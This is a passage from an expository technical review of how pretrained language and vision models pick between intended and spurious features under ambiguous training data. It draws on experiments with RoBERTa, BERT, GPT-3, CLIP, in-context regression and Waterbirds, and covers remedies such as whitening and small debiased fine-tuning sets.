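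The researchers pretrained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from Wikipedia and self-published books. They also tested the released base model, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned each of the 13 models on the nine control tasks and on four versions of each ambiguous task, using three learning rates, for a total of 3,471 runs.

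Most models did almost perfectly on the control tasks, including those pretrained on little text. The exceptions were the tasks about adjectives and "eager to sleep", on which models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly. Warstadt and colleagues left out a model's results on an ambiguous task if the model had failed the corresponding control.

On the fully ambiguous tasks, the 12 smaller-scale models mostly followed the surface rule. Only the released model followed the grammatical rule with any regularity, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time. So models could learn to use most of the grammatical features with little pretraining data, but began to favour them over surface features only after between 1 billion and 30 billion words of pretraining.

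The preference varied by feature. Most models favoured grammar over sentence length, even without any examples that separated the two. But they strongly favoured title case over grammatical features, and to a lesser extent favoured the presence or position of "the". The released model was the only one that usually chose grammar over the presence of "the". It needed some examples that separated grammar from title case to learn even the rule about irregular verbs.

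### A few examples that separate the rules

Models got help in the other versions of each task, where Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences (10, 30 or 100 in a set of 10,000) with ones that fit only the grammatical rule. The table shows roughly when models began to favor the grammatical rule over the surface rule across all tasks.

| Words in pretraining | Separating examples needed, per 10,000 |
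|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 100 |
| 10 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | Already part of the way with none |

The rise in the scores shows that the models had changed rules. A model that had memorised a few dozen exceptions and kept the surface rule for everything else, as with the patched background rule for cows, would have scored close to −1, because the test sentences came from different templates.

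These results show that a model can have a feature without projecting it, to use Goodman's word for extending a predicate from observed cases to new ones. The control results show that a model pretrained on 10 million words can learn to find the main verb, but when "the" predicts the label equally well, the model usually projects "the". Similarly, people can define "grue" and apply it correctly, but they do not use it for predictions. The released model's preference came from its earlier training, much as a predicate becomes entrenched through past use.

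This is the best evidence so far for the second possibility in the introduction, that broad training can favour the intended rule when the labelled examples leave the choice open. But the problem is easier in one respect than Goodman's, where no available example separates "green" from "grue". Ordinary text contains "-ing" verbs with and without "the", so the two features varied independently in RoBERTa's pretraining data and were tied together only in the labelled examples.

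The study also provides little evidence about variety, because it was designed to vary the amount of text. The 12 new models learned from the same two kinds of source in about the same proportions. A billion words will cover more topics and constructions than a million, but the experiment does not separate the effect of that variety from the effect of quantity. The released model was also trained on news, web pages and stories, and the researchers considered smaller networks for the smaller collections to prevent overfitting. The step from 1 billion to 30 billion words, where the preference appeared, therefore changed more than the number of words.

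### One hundred copies of BERT

Chance affects which rule a language model learns, as it did for D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

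On ordinary MNLI pairs, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs on average. The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a test set in which shallow rules fail. One such rule is to answer "implies" whenever all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. This rule wrongly concludes that "the judge thanked the lawyer" implies "the lawyer thanked the judge".

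On pairs where this word-overlap rule fails, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, and guessing would give 50%. On pairs that swap subject and object, like the one about the judge and the lawyer, it ranged from 0% to 66%. Almost all copies were close to perfect on most kinds of pair where the rule gives the right answer. The lowest-scoring copies had evidently learned something like the word-overlap rule, although their MNLI scores were nearly identical to those of the best copies.

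The copies may have found distinct solutions instead of differing only by degree. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work in which the copies that did relatively well on word overlap and those that failed lay in separate basins of the loss, which are regions of weight settings with low error surrounded by worse ones.

About 90% of MNLI's training pairs with complete word overlap have the label "implies", but the other 10% contradict the rule, so the dataset is not fully ambiguous. Those counterexamples and BERT's pretraining were together too weak to determine which rule the copies learned, so arbitrary details of fine-tuning could determine it. BERT was trained on about 3.3 billion words, which is within the range where Warstadt and colleagues found that the preference for grammar emerges. That might help explain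 the variation among the copies, though RoBERTa's training differed from BERT's in other ways and MNLI is a harder task.

### How easily a model can extract each feature

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to predict which feature a model would use. They measured how easily a classifier could learn to detect each feature from the pretrained model. Their measure, minimum description length or MDL, is the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's labels to someone who has the model's representations of the sentences. A feature that a classifier learns quickly and accurately needs few bits. The relative extractability of the intended feature t and the spurious feature s is then

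MDL(s) / MDL(t),

which is above 1 when the intended feature is easier to extract.

They first trained small networks from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples contained a 2 without a 1. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted the spurious rule.

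They then fine-tuned pretrained language models to tell grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairs of intended and spurious features. In one task, the intended feature was the correct use of "ever" and the spurious one was the presence of a word like "not". "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, while "the student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not, although both contain a negation. For each pair, they raised the share of counterexamples like the second sentence from 0% to 50% of the training set and recorded the lowest share at which the model performed almost perfectly.

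Models needed fewer counterexamples when the intended feature was easier to extract relative to the spurious one. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pretrained language model. When the intended feature was clearly easier to extract, models learned it even without counterexamples. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the claim to models that learn from rewards instead of labelled examples.

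These results suggest that more pretraining may create a preference for grammar by making grammatical features easier to extract. Warstadt and colleagues instead concluded that pretraining mainly teaches a model which features matter, since even RoBERTa models with little pretraining could represent most of them. But near-perfect scores on their control tasks only show that a model can learn both features, not that both are equally easy to learn. BERT and T5 also exceeded 99% accuracy on every intended feature when tested on it alone, yet differed greatly in how many counterexamples they needed. Lovering and colleagues did not show that extractability causes the preference, which would require changing how easy a feature is to extract and observing the effect.

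The two findings could fit together if models learn whichever rule gives the shorter description of the training data, counting both the rule and its exceptions. Suppose the surface rule takes 100 fewer bits to describe than the grammatical rule, and each exception to it adds about 13 bits, enough to identify one sentence among 10,000 training sentences. With no exceptions, the surface rule gives the shorter description. Eight exceptions add 104 bits, which makes the grammatical rule's description shorter. If pretraining reduced the original difference to 20 bits, two exceptions would be enough, and if it made the grammatical rule shorter to describe from the start, none would be needed. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) develops a theory of this kind, in which the feature a network relies on depends on the amount of training data. The paper reports that the theory accurately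 predicts behaviour on shifted data in partly artificial tests.

This also fits the simplicity bias of image networks. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that in earlier experiments, when two image features predicted the label equally well, networks usually favoured the one that a linear classifier could decode more easily before training began. On this account, pretraining can change which features are easy to decode by the time fine-tuning starts.

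### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. The prompt usually contains only a few examples, so they often fit several rules.

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with sets of 16 labelled examples. In one task, the eight texts labelled 1 were positive film reviews and the eight labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the labels could stand for sentiment or for subject. The researchers then tested the models on 1,200 texts per task, such as positive restaurant reviews.

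Both versions strongly favoured sentiment, whether the alternative was the subject, the length, the final punctuation mark or a particular word. On tasks with pairs of texts, the original model, davinci, tended to favour shallow features such as word overlap, while text-davinci-002, which had further training to follow instructions, tended to favour the feature that the dataset's makers intended. Averaged over all tasks except sentiment, davinci followed the intended feature on 39.5% of test cases and text-davinci-002 on 59.1%. The two also differed in their pretraining data, and Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training may have included similar tasks. If so, the improvement may come more from training on those tasks than from a general preference for meaning.

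Users also don't always want a model to prefer meaning, since they may need to sort reviews by length or punctuation. Si and colleagues tried several ways to steer the models towards such features. The table shows the average percentage of test cases in which the models followed the alternative feature.

| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Label words that describe the feature | 62.5 | 54.9 |
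| An instruction to use the feature | 44.5 | 54.7 |
| An explanation after each example | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Half the examples fit only the alternative | 65.5 | 51.6 |

Even when eight of the 16 examples ruled out the usual feature, text-davinci-002 followed the alternative only about half the time. The released RoBERTa needed at most ten such examples on one of its harder tasks, although they made up only 0.1% of its training set. The numbers are similar, but fine-tuning repeats each example several times and changes the weights. Naming the feature sometimes worked better than providing evidence for it. With meaningful label words, text-davinci-002 sorted texts by genre (government or fiction) on 95.5% of the test cases, up from 28.7%. The same change did not help it sort by length or word overlap.

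Si and colleagues take this as a sign that in-context learning may work partly by recognising a familiar task, instead of learning the relation between inputs and labels from scratch. They ran the tests in January 2023, and later models may behave differently.

### How many tasks a model needs to see

None of these studies varied the diversity of pretraining directly. Experiments with artificial tasks can, because the researchers generate all of the training data.

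Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on linear regression. Each task has a hidden vector w of eight numbers. The prompt gives up to 16 inputs x with their outputs

y = w · x + noise,

and the model has to predict the next output. The researchers drew M hidden vectors at random before training and used only those vectors in training. They then tested the models on newly drawn ones.

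Two methods for estimating w do well on the training tasks. The memorising method assumes that w is one of the M training vectors and averages them according to how well each fits the prompt:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The general method is ridge regression, which allows any w:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X and y hold the inputs and outputs in the prompt and I is the identity matrix. The memorising method is grue-like, since it works for every task in training and fails on most others. In fact, the training data slightly favour it, because no method has a lower expected error on the M training tasks.

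When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising method and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression, and with enough of them it was nearly as accurate on new tasks as the best possible method. Memorising would have given a lower training error, so the transformer's own inductive bias must have contributed, as Ebtekar and colleagues' counting argument requires.

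The effect of extra data changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, training on more sequences from the same tasks made the transformer more like the memorising method and worse at new tasks. Above it, the extra sequences made the transformer more like ridge regression and better at new tasks. Unlike most of the image experiments, this one clearly separates the effects of quantity and variety.

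The threshold was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks for vectors of 8, 16 and 32 numbers. It therefore grew roughly in proportion to vector length, much more slowly than the number of tasks needed to cover the whole space, which grows exponentially. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, perhaps because it had less capacity to memorise. Training the smaller transformer four times as long did not change its threshold, which is some evidence that the models trained on more varied tasks were not just undertrained.

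### Tasks from outside the training range

The new tasks in that experiment came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so a new w usually lay in a region that training had sampled. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left part of the range out of training. Their hidden vectors had ten numbers and a length of one, so they lay on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. Training used only vectors within an angle φ of a fixed "pole", and the test covered the whole sphere.

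When φ was below about 120°, the transformers did well inside the training region and worse outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. With noisy outputs, the threshold was about 135°. The threshold hardly depended on the number of layers or dimensions.

In ten dimensions, the region within 120° of the pole covers about 94% of the sphere, so models trained on it had to generalize only to the remaining 6%. In three dimensions, the same region covers 75%, but the change still came at about 120°, so the share covered cannot fully explain it. Models trained within 45° of the pole, which is less than 1% of the ten-dimensional sphere, already did somewhat better outside their training region than the optimal Bayesian method for that region, which never estimates a vector outside it.

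Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models with different angles and between 4 and 2,048 training tasks. When trained on few tasks spread over a wide region, the models memorised those tasks and failed on new ones, even inside that region. With many tasks in a narrow region, they handled new tasks there but not elsewhere. Models did well on the whole sphere only when trained on many tasks spread over a wide region. The number of tasks is therefore not enough to measure variety, because many similar tasks can still cover only a small part of the space.

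Specialising also helped the models trained on narrow regions beat ordinary least squares, the standard general method, on tasks from those regions when the prompt contained only a few examples. With so little evidence, a strong assumption about the task helps if it is correct.

### Where the gain stops

In all these regression experiments, the missing tasks had the same form as the training tasks. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that if training tasks come from several subspaces, such as two different planes, transformers can also learn tasks that combine vectors from those subspaces, given a long enough prompt. But Goddard and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers failed when the test vectors were at right angles to all those seen in training.

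Models can fail even on vectors that are combinations of their training vectors. Models trained on narrow regions around the pole failed on most of the sphere, even though every vector on the sphere can be built by adding and scaling vectors from such a region.

Goddard and colleagues describe studies of other shifts, in which transformers failed when the distribution of the inputs changed and largely failed when the relation between inputs and outputs changed, even after training on varied tasks. Their own experiments suggest that more varied training data can help with changed inputs, though the results were noisy. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), a transformer trained on least-squares problems did poorly when the outputs had an unfamiliar distribution. A different architecture, applied repeatedly, had an error 10,000 times smaller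 on such problems, so a limit found with one kind of network may not hold for another.

The most relevant limit is the kind of function included in pretraining. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a transformer given prompts based on functions unlike those in its pretraining behaved as if it were fitting a familiar kind of function to the examples. By this account, a model trained only on linear tasks, even many different ones, would answer a prompt about a curve with the best straight line it could find. More linear tasks would not change that, however widely they were spread, because "fit a line" and "fit whatever function the examples suggest" give the same answers on all of them.

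Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a large language corpus into tasks or measure their diversity. The regression thresholds therefore do not show how much variety a language model needs or which tasks its training data covers.

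## Adapting a broadly trained model on narrow data

Suppose someone fine-tunes CLIP on the 2,000 photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. CLIP's pretraining data probably included cows on beaches, but nothing in the new data contradicts the rule that grass means cow and sand means camel. Pretraining may even make that rule easier to learn, because CLIP has been trained to match millions of pictures with captions about meadows and beaches and can recognise both well.

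The fine-tuning data are therefore again consistent with either rule, and the pretrained model already has the features that each rule needs. RoBERTa often learned the surface rule, although it could learn the grammatical one.

### New conditions and biased data

In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) divide distribution shifts into two kinds. A shift is "in-support" if every new input could reasonably have come from the fine-tuning data, even if such inputs were rare there. For example, 90% of the cats in the training set might be indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors, with the proportions reversed in the new data. A shift is "out-of-support" if some new inputs could not reasonably have come from the fine-tuning data, as when a model trained on daytime photographs has to classify photographs taken at night. They conclude that,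 as a rule of thumb, pretraining can help with out-of-support shifts but not with failures caused by biases in the fine-tuning data.

Their theoretical argument concerns logistic regression, in which a linear classifier gives each input x the score w · x. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and uses gradient descent to minimise

L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y w · x)),

where each label y is 1 or −1. Suppose all the fine-tuning inputs lie in a subspace W, because some features never vary in them, and suppose the loss has a minimum. Fine-tuning then ends at

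ŵ = w* + (the part of the pretrained weights perpendicular to W),

where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so it never changes the perpendicular part. Pretraining can therefore affect predictions for inputs outside W but not for those inside it.

An example with birds shows how this affects spurious features. Let shape be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let background be +1 for water and −1 for land. In the fine-tuning data, background always matches shape, and 10% of the labels are wrong (with no errors, the loss would have no minimum). The training loss then depends only on the sum of the shape and background weights, which gradient descent moves to ln 9, or about 2.2. The difference between the weights keeps its pretrained value, and the score for a waterbird on land equals that difference,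 shape weight minus background weight. If pretraining gave shape a weight of 2 and background 0.5, the score is 1.5 and the model classifies the bird correctly, but swapping the weights makes the score −1.5 and the classification wrong.

Adding some birds on the unusual background, with the same rate of label errors, completely removes the influence of pretraining. In this simple case, the best weights then rely only on shape. But if the shape measurement were noisy, the best weights would also use the background, regardless of the starting weights.

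The theorem assumes fixed features, but real fine-tuning also changes them. Lovering and colleagues' results suggest that pretraining matters partly because it makes some features easier to extract, so a pretrained network might do better than the theorem implies even on an in-support shift.

### Four altered versions of ImageNet

Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in four ways to test the rule of thumb on neural networks. A "tint" mixes each pixel with a colour, giving the colour a quarter of the weight.

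| Shift | Fine-tuning pictures | Test pictures | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have their class's own colour, half a random colour | Random colours | In-support |
| Class frequency | 500 classes rare, 500 common | Frequencies reversed | In-support |
| Unseen tint | No tint | Random colours | Out-of-support |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support |

One experiment compared two pretrained and fine-tuned vision transformers, one of them CLIP, with the same kind of network trained from scratch. The pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on the two out-of-support shifts and almost none on the two in-support shifts.

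The two tint experiments are the most useful to compare because their test pictures have the same kind of random tint. Pretraining helped the model cope with these tints when the fine-tuning pictures had none, but not when the fine-tuning pictures had colours tied to classes. CLIP's features can therefore handle tinted pictures, so the difficulty in the second case must have another cause.

Zero effective robustness does not mean that pretraining was useless, since it can still raise accuracy on both the ordinary and the shifted pictures.

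The learning rate and length of fine-tuning also matter. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP from its zero-shot classifier with a low learning rate or few passes through the data, the model stayed substantially more robust to the spurious tint. But these settings generally gave lower accuracy on both the ordinary and the shifted pictures, so someone who had only biased data to check the model on would reject them.

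The same pattern appears in released models. Of 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet, none had an effective robustness above 1.80 points on ImageNet-V2, although the largest had a billion parameters and was trained on 2 billion image–text pairs. Some did far better than the baseline on ImageNet-Sketch. OpenAI's zero-shot CLIP model was about 5.9 points above a similar baseline on ImageNet-V2, so fine-tuning on ImageNet probably removes much of that lead. This is consistent with Shi and colleagues' objection.

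Cohen-Wang and colleagues also split the natural test sets by how much each picture resembled ImageNet. They trained a classifier to tell ImageNet pictures from, say, sketches, and used its probabilities to estimate how likely each picture was under the two sources:

p_ref(x) / p_shift(x) = [p(ref | x) / p(shift | x)] · [p(shift) / p(ref)].

Pictures with a ratio below 0.2 counted as out-of-support. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretrained models had much more effective robustness on these pictures than on the ones that looked like ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-V2, they had little effective robustness on either group. The researchers suggest that ImageNet-V2 is harder for reasons other than novelty, such as having more difficult examples. These results agree with the rule of thumb, but they are weaker support than the tint experiments because nobody controlled which spurious features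 the natural pictures contained.

The wildlife-camera results of Ramanujan and colleagues fit as well, since a new camera brings scenery that the fine-tuning photographs lack.

### A few counterexamples

However, pretrained models showed some effective robustness to the spurious tint when 90% of the fine-tuning pictures had their class's colour. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this shift is close to an out-of-support one, because randomly tinted pictures were rare enough that it helped to generalise well from a few of them.

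Earlier research on language models reached a similar explanation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite several works from 2020 for the general benefit of pretraining, including *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, by Hendrycks and colleagues. They also describe a study from the same year by Tu and colleagues, who argued that pretraining helps with spurious correlations, when it does, because pretrained models generalise better from the few counterexamples in the fine-tuning data. Warstadt and colleagues' experiments also suggest this, since RoBERTa models with more pretraining needed fewer separating examples.

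More recent results on MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset on which McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, are at least consistent with this. Pairs with a negation word in the second sentence are often labelled "contradicts". In the training split that Holstege and colleagues used, 14,671 pairs have such a word, and about 24% of those have another label. They found much higher worst-group accuracy for DeBERTa-v3, a later pretrained model, than for BERT. They attribute the difference to the various improvements made since BERT, so we can't credit the pretraining data alone.

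If Tu and colleagues are right, the benefit should shrink as the counterexamples disappear.

### Waterbirds with and without exceptions

Waterbirds is a standard test of this problem. Models must label pictures as waterbirds or landbirds, and in the training pictures the background nearly always matches the bird. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, used two versions with 4,795 training pictures each.

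| Version | Waterbird, water | Waterbird, land | Landbird, water | Landbird, land |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 1,057 | 56 | 184 | 3,498 |
| 100% | 1,101 | 0 | 0 | 3,694 |

The 95% version has 240 pictures that contradict the background rule, and the 100% version has none. Liu and colleagues point out that if the task were to label the background as water or land instead of labeling the bird, every picture in the 100% version would keep the same label. A procedure that uses only the pictures and labels must therefore return the same model for both tasks, and that model cannot be right about a waterbird on land in both. The data don't determine which task is intended, so any success on the bird task has to come from something other than the data.

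The table gives worst-group accuracy, in percent. SupER is the method that Liu and colleagues propose.

| Method | 95% version | 100% version |
|---|---:|---:|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 41.6 | 47.9 |
| Ordinary training, ResNet-50 | 64.9 | 46.4 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 70.2 | 48.8 |
| Extra weight on rare groups | 89.3 | 56.4 |
| SupER | 84.4 | 79.7 |
| Backgrounds removed | 85.6 | 83.0 |

Fine-tuned CLIP did 21 points worse without the 240 exceptions, even with the same number of training pictures. Giving rare groups more weight works very well, but only when the training data contains them. The last row comes from ordinary training and testing on the bird alone. It suggests that the birds remained recognisable in the 100% version, so the models that scored below 50% did not learn a rule that was available to them.

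The 100% version is an out-of-support shift, since no training picture shows a waterbird on land. Fine-tuned CLIP was barely ahead of the ordinary ResNet-50, whose score varied by about 7 points between runs, even though the rule of thumb is that pretraining can help with such shifts. As in the logistic regression example, pretraining determines which feature the model relies on, but that feature may be the background.

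The zero-shot figures need checking because they differ by 6.3 points between the two versions. Zero-shot classification uses no training pictures, so a given CLIP model should get the same score on both versions if the prompts and test pictures are the same. The two test sets have the same number of pictures in every group, but the versions come from different earlier papers, so the pictures, prompts or settings may differ. Until the cause is known, it is unsafe to say how much fine-tuning improved on zero-shot CLIP, or to treat the 21-point drop as exact.

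SupER obtains the missing information from the word "bird". It uses CLIP to produce a map of the parts of each picture that matter for the phrase "a bird". It then trains a network whose representation has two parts, each with its own classifier. Training penalises the difference between CLIP's map and the regions that the first classifier uses, while the regions that the second classifier uses have to match the opposite map. Only the first classifier makes predictions after training. Since every picture in the set shows a bird, CLIP's map indicates where to look but not which kind of bird is there.

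This is a good example of broad pretraining helping in a fully ambiguous case, but a person had to name what the labels were about. Liu and colleagues also relied on some exceptions. They chose when to stop training by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which in both versions included birds on the unusual backgrounds. The network did not learn its weights from those pictures, but someone with no exceptions could not have chosen the stopping point this way.

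### Whether CLIP already prefers the background

If pretraining settles the ambiguous case, how CLIP matches images to text before fine-tuning matters. Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, report that on Waterbirds the background matches the phrase "a photo of a bird" better than the bird does, in all four combinations of bird and setting. They divided each picture into 256 patches, grouped similar patches, and compared the vectors of the presumed bird and the presumed background with the vector of the phrase. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the face matched better than its surroundings.

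This result is weak evidence that web data supplied the unintended rule, because the procedure largely guaranteed the sign of the measured gap. Zawish and Davy labeled the group of patches with the lower similarity to the phrase as the bird, because they expected the background to be the spurious feature. For CelebA they reversed the convention.

Blanking out the presumed background and keeping half of the patches raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy by 25.6% of its original value on Waterbirds and by 82.5% on UrbanCars. If the remaining patches had usually missed the object, accuracy would probably have fallen. So the background does seem to mislead CLIP on these two test sets, as it did to some extent on CounterAnimal. But the same treatment lowered worst-group accuracy by 39.7% on MetaShifts, another test set with misleading contexts, so it does not always help.

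Zero-shot worst-group scores below 50% on a two-way choice also suggest that CLIP relies more on the background than on the bird, though it could score that low by answering "landbird" too often.

Zawish and Davy's explanation is that water becomes a more consistent sign of a waterbird than the bird itself, because birds vary a great deal and water looks much the same everywhere. Xue and colleagues' theory predicts the reverse when captions describe how individual animals differ. The two accounts are compatible if most web captions are only about as detailed as "duck on a lake". Neither paper measured this for Waterbirds.

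### How a linear probe chooses between features

Even when a network's features contain the intended information, the final classifier may not use it. The whitening study by Holstege and colleagues shows why this happens in linear probes. On data that a linear classifier can separate, a probe with very little regularisation ends up close to the classifier that separates the classes with the smallest weights. Let λₖ be the variance of the representation along its k-th main direction, and let vₖ be how much that direction contributes to the variation in the classifier's scores. The probe then minimises

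Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ

while keeping every training example at least a fixed margin on the right side of the boundary. Relying on a direction with a variance of 25 costs a twenty-fifth as much as relying equally on one with a variance of 1. If backgrounds account for more of the variation than birds do, the probe will lean on backgrounds. Whitening sets all the variances to 1 and so removes this discount.

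Holstege and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet by fine-tuning it on the biased Waterbirds pictures and then fitting a new final layer to its features. Whitening the features before fitting this layer raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. Whitening used no extra pictures and no information about backgrounds, so the features must already have held better evidence about the birds than the layer used without whitening. Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the spurious feature, but made no significant difference on MNLI. Results were similar with newer encoders, including an image model pretrained with DINO.

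The method assumes that spurious features are the ones with high variance, and Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail. Negation words may not be such a feature, and a model may need them to recognise a real contradiction.

Whitening also depends on counterexamples. For their artificial data, with more irrelevant features than examples, Holstege and colleagues derive the weights that a whitened probe approaches. The weight on the intended feature divided by the weight on the spurious one, with both on the same scale, comes to

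(1 + σ² − ρ²) / (ρσ²).

Here σ is the noise in each feature, and ρ is 0.8 when the spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of examples and 1 when it always agrees. With σ = 0.1, the ratio is about 46 at 90% agreement and 22 at 95%. As agreement approaches 100%, the ratio falls to 1, and the probe's accuracy falls to chance on examples where the features conflict. Whitening can remove a preference for the spurious feature, but it cannot make the probe prefer the intended feature if the two agree in every training example.

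### Small sets without the bias

As a remedy, Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose changing the fine-tuning data. If pretraining already helps a model handle unfamiliar conditions, the fine-tuning set doesn't need to cover them all, so it can be small enough for people to remove its biases by hand.

In CelebA, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. The standard training set has 162,770 pictures, and 1,387 of them show blond men. CLIP fine-tuned on CelebA had very little effective robustness compared with models trained from scratch, so these exceptions were too few for pretraining to help much.

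For the alternative set, the researchers took pictures of women and used an image-editing model to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour. They kept only the changes inside the hair region, because the editor sometimes altered skin or eyes. Each woman appears once as blond and once as not blond, so her age, face and surroundings don't help predict the label. CLIP fine-tuned on just 64 of these pictures had both high accuracy and high effective robustness on CelebA, including on its pictures of men. Networks trained from scratch on such pictures were also robust relative to their accuracy, but needed many more examples to reach similar accuracy.

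This works without a list of spurious features. Whoever makes the set only has to know the intended feature and be able to change it without changing anything else. Just balancing the numbers of blond and non-blond men and women was less effective. The figure of 64 somewhat understates the effort, since the researchers drew their sets from a pool of 16,000 pictures and compared training settings on 32 sets of each size.

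Researchers who cannot edit the data can combine pretraining with a method that targets bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on satellite images, training on images from 2002 to 2012 and testing on images from 2016 and 2017. They measured accuracy in the region where the model did worst. Starting from CLIP's pretrained weights improved this accuracy, as did refitting the final layer with equal total weight on each region, and doing both improved it more. The two changes corrected mostly different images, which is good evidence that they address different failures.

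Refitting the layer requires knowing the groups, and editing hair requires being able to isolate it. Both are harder for a subtle disease in a scan. Editing can also introduce a new spurious feature. If most of the original women were not blond, as in CelebA as a whole, then most of the blond pictures in the new set were edited, and a model could have learned to detect traces of the editing. CLIP did well on unedited test pictures, which suggests that it did not rely much on such traces here, but someone using the method on another task would need to check.
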